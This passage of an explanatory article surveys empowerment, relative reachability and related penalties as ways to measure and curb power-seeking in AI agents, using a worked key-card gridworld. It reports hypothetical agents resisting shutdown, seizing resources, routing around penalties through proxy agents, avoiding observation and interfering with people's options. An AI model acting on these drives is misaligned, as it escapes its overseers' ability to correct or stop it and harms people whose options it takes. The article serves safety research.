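# Empowerment and option-set penalties as measures of power-seeking in agents

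## What it means to measure an agent's power

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. AI safety researchers use "power" to mean what an agent could bring about from its current situation, whether or not it does. The outcomes, states or goals it could reach make up its option set. Since 2005, researchers have proposed several ways to measure this power. Empowerment, which grew partly out of biology, measures in bits how much control an agent has over its own later observations. Option-set penalties, which come from AI safety, compare what an agent could do after an action with what it could have done otherwise, and lower its reward for the change.

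One hope is that penalizing an agent for gaining power will keep it from gaining much, even if its designers gave it the wrong goal. Whether that would work depends on how each measure calculates power.

### Why penalise a gain in power

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies whatever their design. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorted the drives into four groups and derived each from that goal, though the reasoning doesn't depend on chess. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. Computing power and money for chess books and tutors would help it win, so it has a reason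 to break into computers and rob banks if nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Developing a more efficient search algorithm takes effort once and helps for as long as the robot runs, and completely redesigning itself could help even more.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that, for most objectives, the best plan includes gaining power and resources. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), illustrates it with an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine that must prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to raise its chance of success. The machine does this because the plan scores highest, not out of ill will. Such thought experiments assume a system that plans very well, and they are only as convincing as that assumption. The thesis also proves a version of the claim for a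 broad class of formal decision problems, using theorems that first appeared in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

An agent's power is especially worrying when its goal is wrong. Turner describes goal-setting as a repeated game in which the designers specify a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what they got wrong and correct it. Most mistakes last only one round. But an agent that has secured itself against shutdown, or has taken the resources people would need to stop it, can end the game with the mistake uncorrected.

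In *Impact Regularization*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, Turner and Multicore ask, "what if we penalize the AI for gaining power?" On their account, goal-directed systems seem to have a reason to do people catastrophic harm only because it would gain them power for their own ends. If gaining power no longer benefited them, they would lose that reason. The proposal appeals to designers because they can apply the penalty without knowing the right goal. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such proposals, goes further. It describes an added benefit of attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Under this penalty, the agent has no incentive to amass power or improve itself.

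Omohundro (2009) gave a reason to doubt these penalties before any of them existed. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, he considered giving a system something like a revulsion against altering its own code. He expected a capable system to treat the revulsion as another problem to solve. It might build proxy agents to run the computations it cannot run itself, or write an interpreted layer on top of its code and alter only that layer. He thought it hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves, and recommended working on their goals instead.

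An option-set penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so the agent has less to gain from getting around it than from getting around an ordinary barrier. But the revulsion in Omohundro's example also changed the agent's goals, and it failed because it covered only the agent's own code. The objection therefore applies to any penalty whose measure leaves out the proxy agent or the extra layer. Turner claims to have a method for reducing an agent's impact, but does not claim to have one that reliably prevents power-seeking.

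### The key-card world

A small invented world can be used to define the terms. An agent moves between a hall and an office, taking one action at each time step. From the hall it can also try the door of a vault, which opens only if the agent holds a key card. The card hangs in the office, where the agent can take it or put it back. The result of each action is certain.

| State | Wait | Move | Third action |
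|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, no card | stay | to the office, no card | try the vault door: stay in the hall |
| Office, no card | stay | to the hall, no card | take the card: office, with card |
| Office, with card | stay | to the hall, with card | put the card back: office, no card |
| Hall, with card | stay | to the office, with card | try the vault door: vault, with card |
| Vault, with card | stay | to the hall, with card | none |

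Researchers call a world of this kind a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation, including everything in the past that could affect the future. This world has five states. The hall counts as two, because trying the vault door has a different result with the card than without it. An action is a choice open to the agent in a state. The agent has three actions in the hall and the office, and two in the vault. Waiting is the no-op, the designated action of doing nothing, which several of the penalties need as a point of comparison.

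A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. The key-card world has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 policies that never choose at random.

The agent's goal is expressed as a reward, a number it receives after each action. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the vault and 0 for every other step. Discounting reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes from the next action, 0.9 if it comes one action later, and 0.81 if it comes two actions later. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* derives that a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. *Markov Decision Processes*, a set of MIT course notes, also interprets discounting as a probability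 of 1 − γ that the world ends at each step, so γ = 0.9 gives an expected lifetime of ten steps.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Under the policy of always waiting, the hall is worth 0 for the vault goal. Under the best policy the figures look like this:

- hall with the card: 10, since the agent can walk straight in and stay
- office with the card: 0.9 × 10 = 9
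- office without the card: 0.9 × 9 = 8.1
- hall without the card: 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29

The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows the policy. When the agent is in the office without the card and will follow the best policy afterwards, taking the card has a Q-value of 8.1 and waiting has a Q-value of 7.29. The gap is small because an agent that waits can still take the card one step later.

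Some measures replace the discount factor with a horizon, a fixed number of steps beyond which nothing counts. The length of the horizon can change the agent's decision. In the MIT notes, an agent can reach a reward of 5 in one step or a reward of 100 in two, and it should take the 5 if only one step remains. In the key-card world, an agent in the office without the card needs three steps to reach the vault, because it must take the card, go to the hall, and open the door. With a two-step horizon, the card is therefore worth nothing to that agent for the vault goal.

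The textbook chapter counts as environment whatever the agent cannot change at will, which usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors. The agent is only the part that chooses. This convention will cause trouble later, because a robot that fits itself with a stronger arm has formally changed its environment, and a better way of choosing has no obvious place among the states. In the key-card world, the agent can pick up a tool but cannot make either kind of improvement.

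### Counting in bits

Empowerment needs two further ideas, both from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47, because most of the time the result is no surprise.

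Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about one thing goes away, on average, when one learns another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Let X be the position of a light switch, which somebody sets by tossing a fair coin, and Y the state of the lamp. If the wiring is sound, the switch settles the lamp completely and the mutual information is 1 bit. With a cut wire it is 0. Now suppose the contact is loose, so that the lamp lights only half the time when the switch is on and never when it is off. The lamp is then lit a quarter of the time, which gives H(Y) = 0.81, and half a bit of uncertainty remains on average after a look at the switch. The mutual information is 0.31 bits.

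That last figure depends on the coin as well as the wire. Someone who turns the switch on only 40% of the time sends slightly more information through the same loose contact, 0.32 bits, which is the most that any frequency allows. This maximum is called the channel capacity. It depends only on the wiring, so it stays the same even if nobody ever touches the switch. Empowerment applies the same idea to an agent, with its possible actions in place of the switch and its later observations in place of the lamp.

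### What there is to count

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) opens its introduction to the measure with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, and they could say so with no bottle in the house and without imagining their future lives with and without it. Being prepared has value even before one knows what one is preparing for. A key card is useful in the same way. The paper treats preparedness as something an organism does well to seek, while AI safety researchers worry about machines seeking much the same thing.

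A measure of power might consider at least four things. Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can reliably control. A second approach counts the states the agent can reach. This leads to relative reachability, the subject of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been, but not for making them easier to reach. Attainable utility preservation uses a list of goals and measures how well the agent could do at each if it pursued that goal from now on. A fourth approach could count the options of the people around the agent instead of measuring the agent's own abilities. It rests on the view, also found on Turner and Multicore's page, that an event has an impact on people when it makes them more or less able to achieve their goals.

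Power-seeking usually means choosing actions that increase one's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose the agent is in the office and takes the card. This seems to fit the definition in one respect, because the vault is now two steps away instead of three. But the agent could already reach the vault, and it can hang the card up again in one step. Having the card makes no difference to the goal of standing in the hall, and it leaves the agent slightly worse placed for the goal of being in the office without the card. The effect on a clerk who also needed the vault would be larger, since the clerk could not get in until the agent gave the card up.

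The agent's task also affects how we should interpret its taking the card. This is part of the errand if the agent was sent to fetch a document from the vault, but it looks like hoarding if the agent's task is to stand in the hall. A measure based only on what the agent could do gives the same number in both cases.

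## Empowerment: control as the capacity of a channel

In the board game Othello, a player with no better plan does well to keep as many legal moves open as possible. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, saw the same pattern in chimpanzees that compete for rank and in people and states that strive for money and power. They summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They named their measure of how open the options are "empowerment" and offered it as a drive, something for an animal or a robot to increase when it has no particular task.

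Klyubin and colleagues gave a biological reason in a second paper of the same year, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They argued that death alone gives evolution too little feedback to explain how well animals cope with a hostile world, but that a built-in sense of which situations leave more options would guide each animal during its own life. They recommend that an agent unsure what to do choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control.

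### From actions to readings

Suppose an agent commits itself to a sequence of n actions, carries it out, and then reads its sensor once. Klyubin and colleagues define the n-step empowerment of the agent's current state s as the capacity of the channel from the sequence to the reading:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Oₜ₊ₙ | s),

where Aⁿ is the sequence of actions, Oₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later, and p(aⁿ) is a probability distribution over sequences. If a hundred different actions all lead to the same reading, empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent can reliably bring about either of two readings, it is 1 bit.

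The agent never has to act according to the distribution that achieves the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes this distribution as a device for scoring the state. An agent that seeks empowerment compares the scores of the states it could move to and heads for the highest. Effective empowerment instead measures how much information the agent's actual policy transmits. It matters for language-model agents because their behaviour is easier to sample than their full range of possible actions.

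Mutual information under a fixed distribution is easier to compute than capacity, but it requires an assumption about how often the agent takes each action. Assuming that all actions are equally likely can greatly understate the agent's control. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly at random, they put the mutual information at about 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Capacity is calculated with the last action taken half the time, and comes to 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which reflects the agent's choice between two states.

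Longer sequences make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues also describe a world of three states, one of them a dead end. In one of the other states, the agent has two actions with two distinct outcomes. As the sequences grow from one step to five, more of them run into the dead end, and the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 to 1.14 under random choice but stays at 2 at capacity.

Capacity also distinguishes control from correlation. If a man carries an umbrella on cloudy days, the mutual information between umbrella and rain is positive, even though he has no control over the rain. As Salge and colleagues explain, empowerment uses the probabilities that result when somebody sets the action from outside, regardless of what the agent would have done. If the man tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to carry the umbrella, its correlation with rain would disappear.

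### Counting outcomes, and how far ahead to count

In a deterministic world, the action sequence determines the reading, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the reading. That entropy is highest when all possible readings are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible readings. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, an October 2026 paper, gives this result as a lemma and credits it to Salge and colleagues.

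An agent on an endless square grid can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensor shows its position. After n steps it could be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which gives 5 cells (2.32 bits) after one step and 61 cells (5.93 bits) after five. The five actions allow 3,125 different five-step sequences, but most of them end in the same cells as others and add nothing to the agent's empowerment.

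The same count works in the key-card world, if the agent can sense both its room and whether it holds the card. From the hall without the card, one action can leave it in the hall or take it to the office. Trying the vault door has the same result as waiting, so three actions give two outcomes and 1 bit. With the card, the door opens, and three outcomes give 1.58 bits. The figures for all five states, in bits, are:

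| State | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, no card | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Office, no card | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Office, with card | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Hall, with card | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Vault, with card | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 |

An agent in the hall can reach all five states in four steps whether or not it has the card, so having the card doesn't change its empowerment at that horizon. An agent without the card has time to fetch it and enter the vault, and one that has it can put it back and return. Starting without the card is no disadvantage here because nobody else in this world can take it first.

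Short horizons have the opposite fault. Taking the card in the office leaves the agent's one-step empowerment at 1.58 bits. Empowerment increases only at the two-step horizon, from 2 to 2.32 bits, and is unchanged at three or more steps. The definition gives no reason to choose the two-step horizon, and in a larger world nobody could find the equivalent horizon by filling in a table of values.

The table also shows how empowerment differs from a goal. An agent that maximized two-step empowerment would take the card and then stay in the office with it, since every other state scores lower. It would never enter the vault, which has only one way out.

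Klyubin and colleagues found the same dependence on the horizon in a 10 × 10 maze. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and reflected only the walls next to the agent. With five steps, the range was 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells. With ten steps, the cells with high empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, so a fairly local calculation reflected a property of the whole maze.

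Jung and colleagues use the word "gateways" for places that open up a new part of the world, such as the spot where a taxi can pick up a passenger. Empowerment usually detects a gateway only if it lies within the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe the problem with a very long horizon. In 100 steps, an agent could reach every cell of their 100-cell maze from any other, so all cells score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to prefer one place to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". It makes empowerment awkward for detecting gains in power, because the score stops changing once the agent can reach every cell.

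### Control that the agent cannot observe

In the original definition, the channel runs from the agent's actions to its own sensor, so only effects that the agent can perceive count. Klyubin and colleagues' second paper gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

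They tested the effect of sensors by placing a box on the open grid and computing five-step empowerment around it. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far away to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because routes that ended in the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could change the world in exactly the same ways. A box that would not move lowered empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at the lowest, whether or not the agent could see it, because the agent perceived the box indirectly through the cells it could no longer reach.

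Suppose the agent in the key-card world can sense only which room it is in. In the office, its two-step empowerment is 1 bit without the card and 1.58 bits with it. The card raises empowerment even though the agent can't sense it, because it lets the agent reach the vault, which the agent can sense. Neither number reflects the fact that the clerk cannot get in while the agent holds the card. Measuring the clerk's options would require repeating the calculation with the clerk's actions as the input.

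Empowerment measured through the agent's own sensor leaves out effects the agent can't observe, which is a serious gap in a measure of dangerous power. An agent that could shut down a power station in another town, but would never receive any sign that it had done so, has no empowerment over the station. One remedy is to replace the agent's sensor with the state of the world. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows that the two versions agree in a deterministic world when the sensor gives different readings for the different final states that the agent would use to reach capacity. Otherwise, the sensor-based figure is lower.

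Measuring empowerment over states requires deciding what a state includes, and too much detail is as bad as too little. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent whose sensor records every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so empowerment everywhere equals the logarithm of the number of sequences. Better sensors can also raise empowerment without any change in the world, and Klyubin and colleagues used this to evolve sensor layouts in simulation.

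### Computing capacity when outcomes are uncertain

Once chance enters, outcomes overlap and counting no longer works. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It searches for the best distribution over action sequences as follows:

1. Give every sequence the same probability. None may start at zero, because the later steps only multiply and could never revive it.
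2. Score each sequence by how far its outcomes stand out from the average. For sequence a the score is d(a) = Σ p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)], where the sum runs over readings o, and p(o) is the probability of that reading under the current distribution over sequences.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Compute the new scores and average them, weighted by the new probabilities. This is the current estimate of capacity. Repeat from step 3 until it stops changing.

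The lamp with the loose contact is a good test because its capacity is already known. At the start, "on" and "off" each have probability 0.5. "On" scores 0.21 bits and "off" scores 0.42, for an average of 0.31. "Off" scores higher because it always leaves the lamp dark, while "on" is unreliable. Step 3 moves some probability to "off", which leaves "on" with 0.46 and raises the average to 0.317. After more rounds, "on" settles at 0.4, both scores equal 0.32 bits, and no further shift raises the average.

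Empowerment is slow to compute because there are so many action sequences. Five actions over ten steps make almost ten million. When the state is continuous, as with the angle of a robot arm, step 2 also needs an integral that has no general solution. Jung and colleagues estimate it from random samples, but the computing time grows with the square of the number of sequences. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) judged this too slow for a robot to use while running. They replaced the sampling with neural networks that output normal distributions, for which the comparison has an exact formula.

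The variational method avoids listing sequences at all. Mohamed and Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), applied it to empowerment. A second model, q, looks at the starting state s and the final state s′ and tries to guess which actions the agent took. The better it guesses, the more of the agent's choice must have left a trace in the outcome:

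I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | s, s′)],

where E stands for the average over actions and outcomes. Training alternates between improving the guesses and improving the distribution over actions. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that a limit on the entropy of the actions keeps the process from diverging. The right-hand side never exceeds the true mutual information and equals it only if the guesses are as good as they can be. For someone who wants a warning of growing power, the error runs in the wrong direction: a poorly trained q makes the agent look weaker than it is.

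With continuous actions, an agent with perfectly precise actions and sensors would have infinite empowerment, because a real number can carry unlimited information. The linear-Gaussian method keeps empowerment finite by adding noise and limiting effort. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) set out its current form in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They first make a linear approximation of how the final state responds to small pushes. They then draw the pushes from a normal distribution, limit their total power, and add normally distributed noise to the sensor. This splits the channel into independent directions. A direction with gain g (its response relative to the noise) that receives power P contributes ½ log₂(1 + gP) bits. A procedure called water-filling divides the total power among the directions, so that the most responsive ones get the most and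 the weakest may get none.

The method is fast, but its answer in bits depends on the noise and budget the researcher picks. Salge and colleagues concede that this kind of limit on effort is there to make the problem solvable. *C-STEP* (2026) shows that for small, uniform noise, the choice shifts every state's score by the same amount, so the ranking of states stays the same even though the absolute figure means little. The linear step loses more because it considers only small pushes, so it may miss an option that takes one large, deliberate effort.

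### Letting the agent look as it goes

The calculations so far assume an open loop, in which the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose that in the key-card world the agent fails half the time when it tries to pick up the card. A fixed plan can't simply include a second attempt, because repeating the action would put the card back if the first attempt had worked. An agent that can look at its hand can try again only when the first attempt failed.

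Closed-loop empowerment allows for feedback from readings to later actions. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Capdepuy replaced mutual information with directed information in 2011. Directed information takes the readings in order and adds up what the actions so far reveal about each new reading, beyond what the earlier readings already revealed. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings, though they also cite an example of Capdepuy's in which it raised empowerment.

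*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* adds feedback to the original measure and scores the whole path through the states instead of only the final one. The result is never smaller than the open-loop value, because the policies it considers include fixed action sequences and the path includes the final state.

The second change matters even where feedback is useless, as in the ordinary key-card world, where outcomes are certain. From the hall, the agent can trace 35 different four-step paths without the card and 60 with it, or 5.13 bits against 5.91. The endpoint measure gave 2.32 bits for both. At longer horizons the gap settles at about 0.8 bits, because an agent that starts with the card always has more paths available. The card's effect was therefore missing from the earlier four-step figures partly because they counted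 only where the agent ends up.

### What agents do when they seek empowerment

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment maximisation on a simulated pendulum. The motor at the pivot was too weak to lift the pole in one go, so the pole had to swing back and forth first. The agent had five motor settings. It computed the three-step empowerment of each state it could move to next and chose the setting that led to the highest value. Although it had no other goal, it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, almost as directly as a controller optimised for that task. Karl and colleagues later used a faster method and also found that empowerment was highest when the pole was upright.

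The same rule kept a simulated bicycle from falling. A fallen bicycle doesn't respond to any action, so its empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues suggested representing death in the same way if a predator were added to the maze. An agent that maximises empowerment avoids being switched off for the same reason, even though no one gave it the goal of surviving.

The agents had a good deal of human help with these tasks. Jung and colleagues chose the horizon and the noise for each task by trial and error, looking for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour. For a two-jointed gymnast that had to swing up into a handstand, they supplied a ready-made balancing action. When the pendulum agent had to learn how its world worked, it settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes, while RMAX, a standard learning algorithm with an explicit goal, needed between 23 and 165. But RMAX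 also used a cruder model of the world, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment. The agent has most control in the upright position, which was also the goal in these tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that empowerment would fail if the task were to hold the pole at a slant.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, then let agents alter their surroundings. In a three-dimensional world of blocks modelled on the game Minecraft, agents with different abilities rebuilt the landscape in recognisably different ways. They dealt with hazards and made more of the world accessible to themselves. Shah and colleagues joined two agents by a tendon and had each maximise its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but when one was stronger, it came to dominate the other.

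## Penalising influence and lost reachability

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a 2025 paper about idealised agents with unlimited computing power, argues that an agent drawn to high-empowerment states will often appear to seek power. According to the paper, the drive to keep options open is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the power serves no further goal. An obvious response is to lower the agent's reward for every bit of empowerment it has.

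In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed this idea under the heading "Penalize Influence". They imagined a cleaning robot carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never intends to use the water there, they would prefer it not to be in a position to cause that much damage. Empowerment seemed to capture this kind of position, since an agent locked in a small room has less empowerment than one with a key.

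### Three objections to an empowerment penalty

Amodei and colleagues thought penalising empowerment would not quite work as written, because empowerment measures "precision of control over the environment more than total impact". They gave three examples of what could go wrong.

Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. It has two choices, so its empowerment is at most one bit. A longer horizon doesn't raise this if the only difference at the end is whether the power is on. A more detailed description of the state doesn't raise it either, because the houses all go dark together. An agent with separate switches for twenty desk lamps, and enough time to set them all, can produce 2²⁰ combinations, or 20 bits. The penalty would be twenty times as large for the lamps as for the blackout, because empowerment doesn't take into account what the outcomes mean to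 anyone.

The opposite error occurs when somebody in the environment writes down everything the agent does. Like the sensor that Salge and colleagues imagined, which recorded every action, the notes give the agent what Amodei and colleagues call "maximum empowerment", however little it affects anything else. In the key-card world, a complete written record would raise four-step empowerment in the hall without the card from 2.32 bits to 6.34, because the agent has 81 possible sequences there. If the observer later acts on the notes, the agent does have some real influence through them, but if nobody uses them, the extra four bits measure nothing that matters. The penalty would also give the agent a reason to avoid being watched, which is a bad incentive for a safety measure.

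In the third example, an agent can either break a vase or leave it alone, so it has one bit of empowerment over the vase until the vase is broken and none afterwards. If the penalty is one point of reward per bit per step and γ = 0.9, the agent loses a discounted total of 10 points by leaving the vase intact forever and nothing by breaking it immediately. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to break the vase, because doing so removes the option of breaking it.

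The key-card world has a similar problem. Empowerment over two steps is the same in the vault as in the hall without the card. A penalty on empowerment therefore does not distinguish an agent that has shut itself in the vault with the only card from one that has walked away without it.

Amodei and colleagues still thought the example showed that a simple measure could capture a very general notion of influence, and they suggested looking for better variants. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, proposed minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" component of empowerment. One way to do this is to penalise the agent only when an action leaves it with less empowerment than doing nothing would have, so that it has no reason to break the vase.

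However, an agent's empowerment could stay the same while its options changed. Suppose the agent can reach four outcomes if it waits, but if it acts, it destroys one and creates a new one. Its empowerment is 2 bits either way, so it pays no penalty for the outcome it destroyed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* raises this objection and concludes that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some side effects. To catch them, the penalty has to compare the options one by one.

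*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes empowerment and side-effect measures as different ways of reducing the same set of feasible outcomes to a single number. Empowerment in effect measures the size of the set, so it does not reflect which outcomes the set contains.

### Relative reachability

Victoria Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind designed relative reachability to make this comparison. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

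R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. A state where the agent already is has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has 0. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. Setting γ to 1 removes the effect of distance and leaves only the probability that the agent could ever get there.

The penalty compares the agent's current state, s, with the state it would be in under the baseline, s′:

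d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states. The difference is positive if the action made a state harder to reach and negative if it made the state easier to reach. Taking the maximum with zero, called truncation, replaces negative differences with zero, so only lost reachability adds to the penalty. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times d, where β sets the weight of the penalty. β should be small enough that the agent still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, but large enough that it takes a few extra steps to avoid breaking a vase.

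Now let the agent in the key-card world take the card in the office, with γ = 0.9 and doing nothing as the baseline. The result is:

| State y | Steps away after waiting | Steps away after taking the card | R after waiting | R after taking the card | Counted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, no card | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Office, no card | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Office, with card | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
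| Hall, with card | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Vault, with card | 3 | 2 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 |

The losses add up to 0.19, and dividing by five states gives a penalty of 0.038. The whole penalty comes from the two states without the card, each of which is now one step further away. The vault is one step closer, but this doesn't change the penalty. With γ = 1, the penalty for taking the card would be zero, because the agent can put it back and every state remains reachable.

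### Tests in small grid worlds

Krakovna and her colleagues compared their measure with a simpler penalty that depends only on how easily the agent can return to the baseline state. In one test, Box from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back.

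Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. The simpler penalty is therefore at its maximum on both routes, and the agent takes the short one. Likewise, this penalty would be no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Relative reachability penalises the short route more, because a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else. On a scale where 0 means the box ends up in the corner and 1 means the agent takes the safe route, the simpler penalty scored 0 and relative reachability scored close to 1.

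The researchers chose the weight β by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one that did best on a score of what the designers really wanted, which was hidden from the agent. A designer who has given an agent the wrong goal by mistake has no such score to consult, so the tests are better evidence that a good weight exists than that a designer could find it. The method also needs the reachability between every pair of states, which the paper says is not practical in anything more complex than a grid world.

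Deciding what to include in a state raises another difficulty. Suppose the observer with the notebook now keeps permanent notes. Once the agent has taken the card, it can never reach a state in which the notes show that it waited. Every state it could have reached after waiting is now out of reach, so the penalty is as large as it can be. The same is true of any other action the observer writes down, so the penalty no longer distinguishes small effects from large ones. Almost everything an agent does in the real world leaves some lasting trace, so relative reachability needs a description of the world that omits most traces.

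Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans discuss this remedy, which they take from earlier work, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). They point out that an advanced system might benefit from changing how it represents the world, and its designers would then no longer control the level of detail. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna accepted that a useful measure of impact probably has to include some information about human preferences, which she suggested could enter through the description of states or the weights given to them.

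### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Breaking a vase, for example, is a problem because somebody may want to put flowers in it.

One approach gives the agent an extra reward for being able to complete a future task that nobody has chosen yet. In the basic version, each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. If target i is Nᵢ steps away, its value to the agent is γ^Nᵢ. The extra reward is proportional to the average of these values.

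An agent with this reward has a reason to stop other people from using things up. If a person is about to eat a piece of sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent does better by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They test for it by removing the reward for the current task and checking whether the agent can still gain by departing from its default behaviour. In their simplest example, the default leads from one state to another with no way back. With γ = 0.9, the agent gains by staying where it is unless the second state is at least ten times as likely as the first to be the target of the future task.

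To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default behaviour. Both agents set off for the target of the future task, and whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. When outcomes are certain, the value of a task becomes

min(γⁿ, γⁿ′),

where n is the real agent's distance from the target and n′ is the reference agent's. If the sushi would have been eaten anyway, the reference agent can't complete a task that requires it, and the real agent earns nothing by saving it.

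In the key-card world, an agent that has taken the card could enter the vault in two steps, but the reference agent, still in the office without the card, needs three. The real agent would have to wait for the reference agent, so the vault is worth 0.729 whether or not the real agent took the card. Over all five states, the average value falls from 0.868 after waiting to 0.830 after taking the card. The difference is again 0.038, because in deterministic worlds this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The derivation justifies the penalty better but doesn't make it more sensitive to power.

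Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method in several grid worlds, including one in which the agent had to collect coins without pushing boxes into places where it couldn't retrieve them. With two boxes, an agent with no extra reward caused two side effects per episode. So did an agent whose only extra reward was for being able to return to its starting state, since collecting a coin had already made that impossible. An agent using the exact version of the future-task method caused none. The exact version ran out of memory with three boxes, but a neural-network approximation reduced side effects from three per episode to about one. In these experiments, the researchers used the highest weight that still let the agent do its task, and choosing the weight this way doesn't require a hidden score.

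Their proof that the method avoids interference covers only deterministic worlds. On AXRP, Krakovna illustrated the difficulty with the example of a person who has a 10% chance of coming in to eat the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi alone if the person comes, and should not destroy it if the person doesn't. To do both, the agent has to compare against what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than against an average over both possibilities.

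### Losses, gains and power

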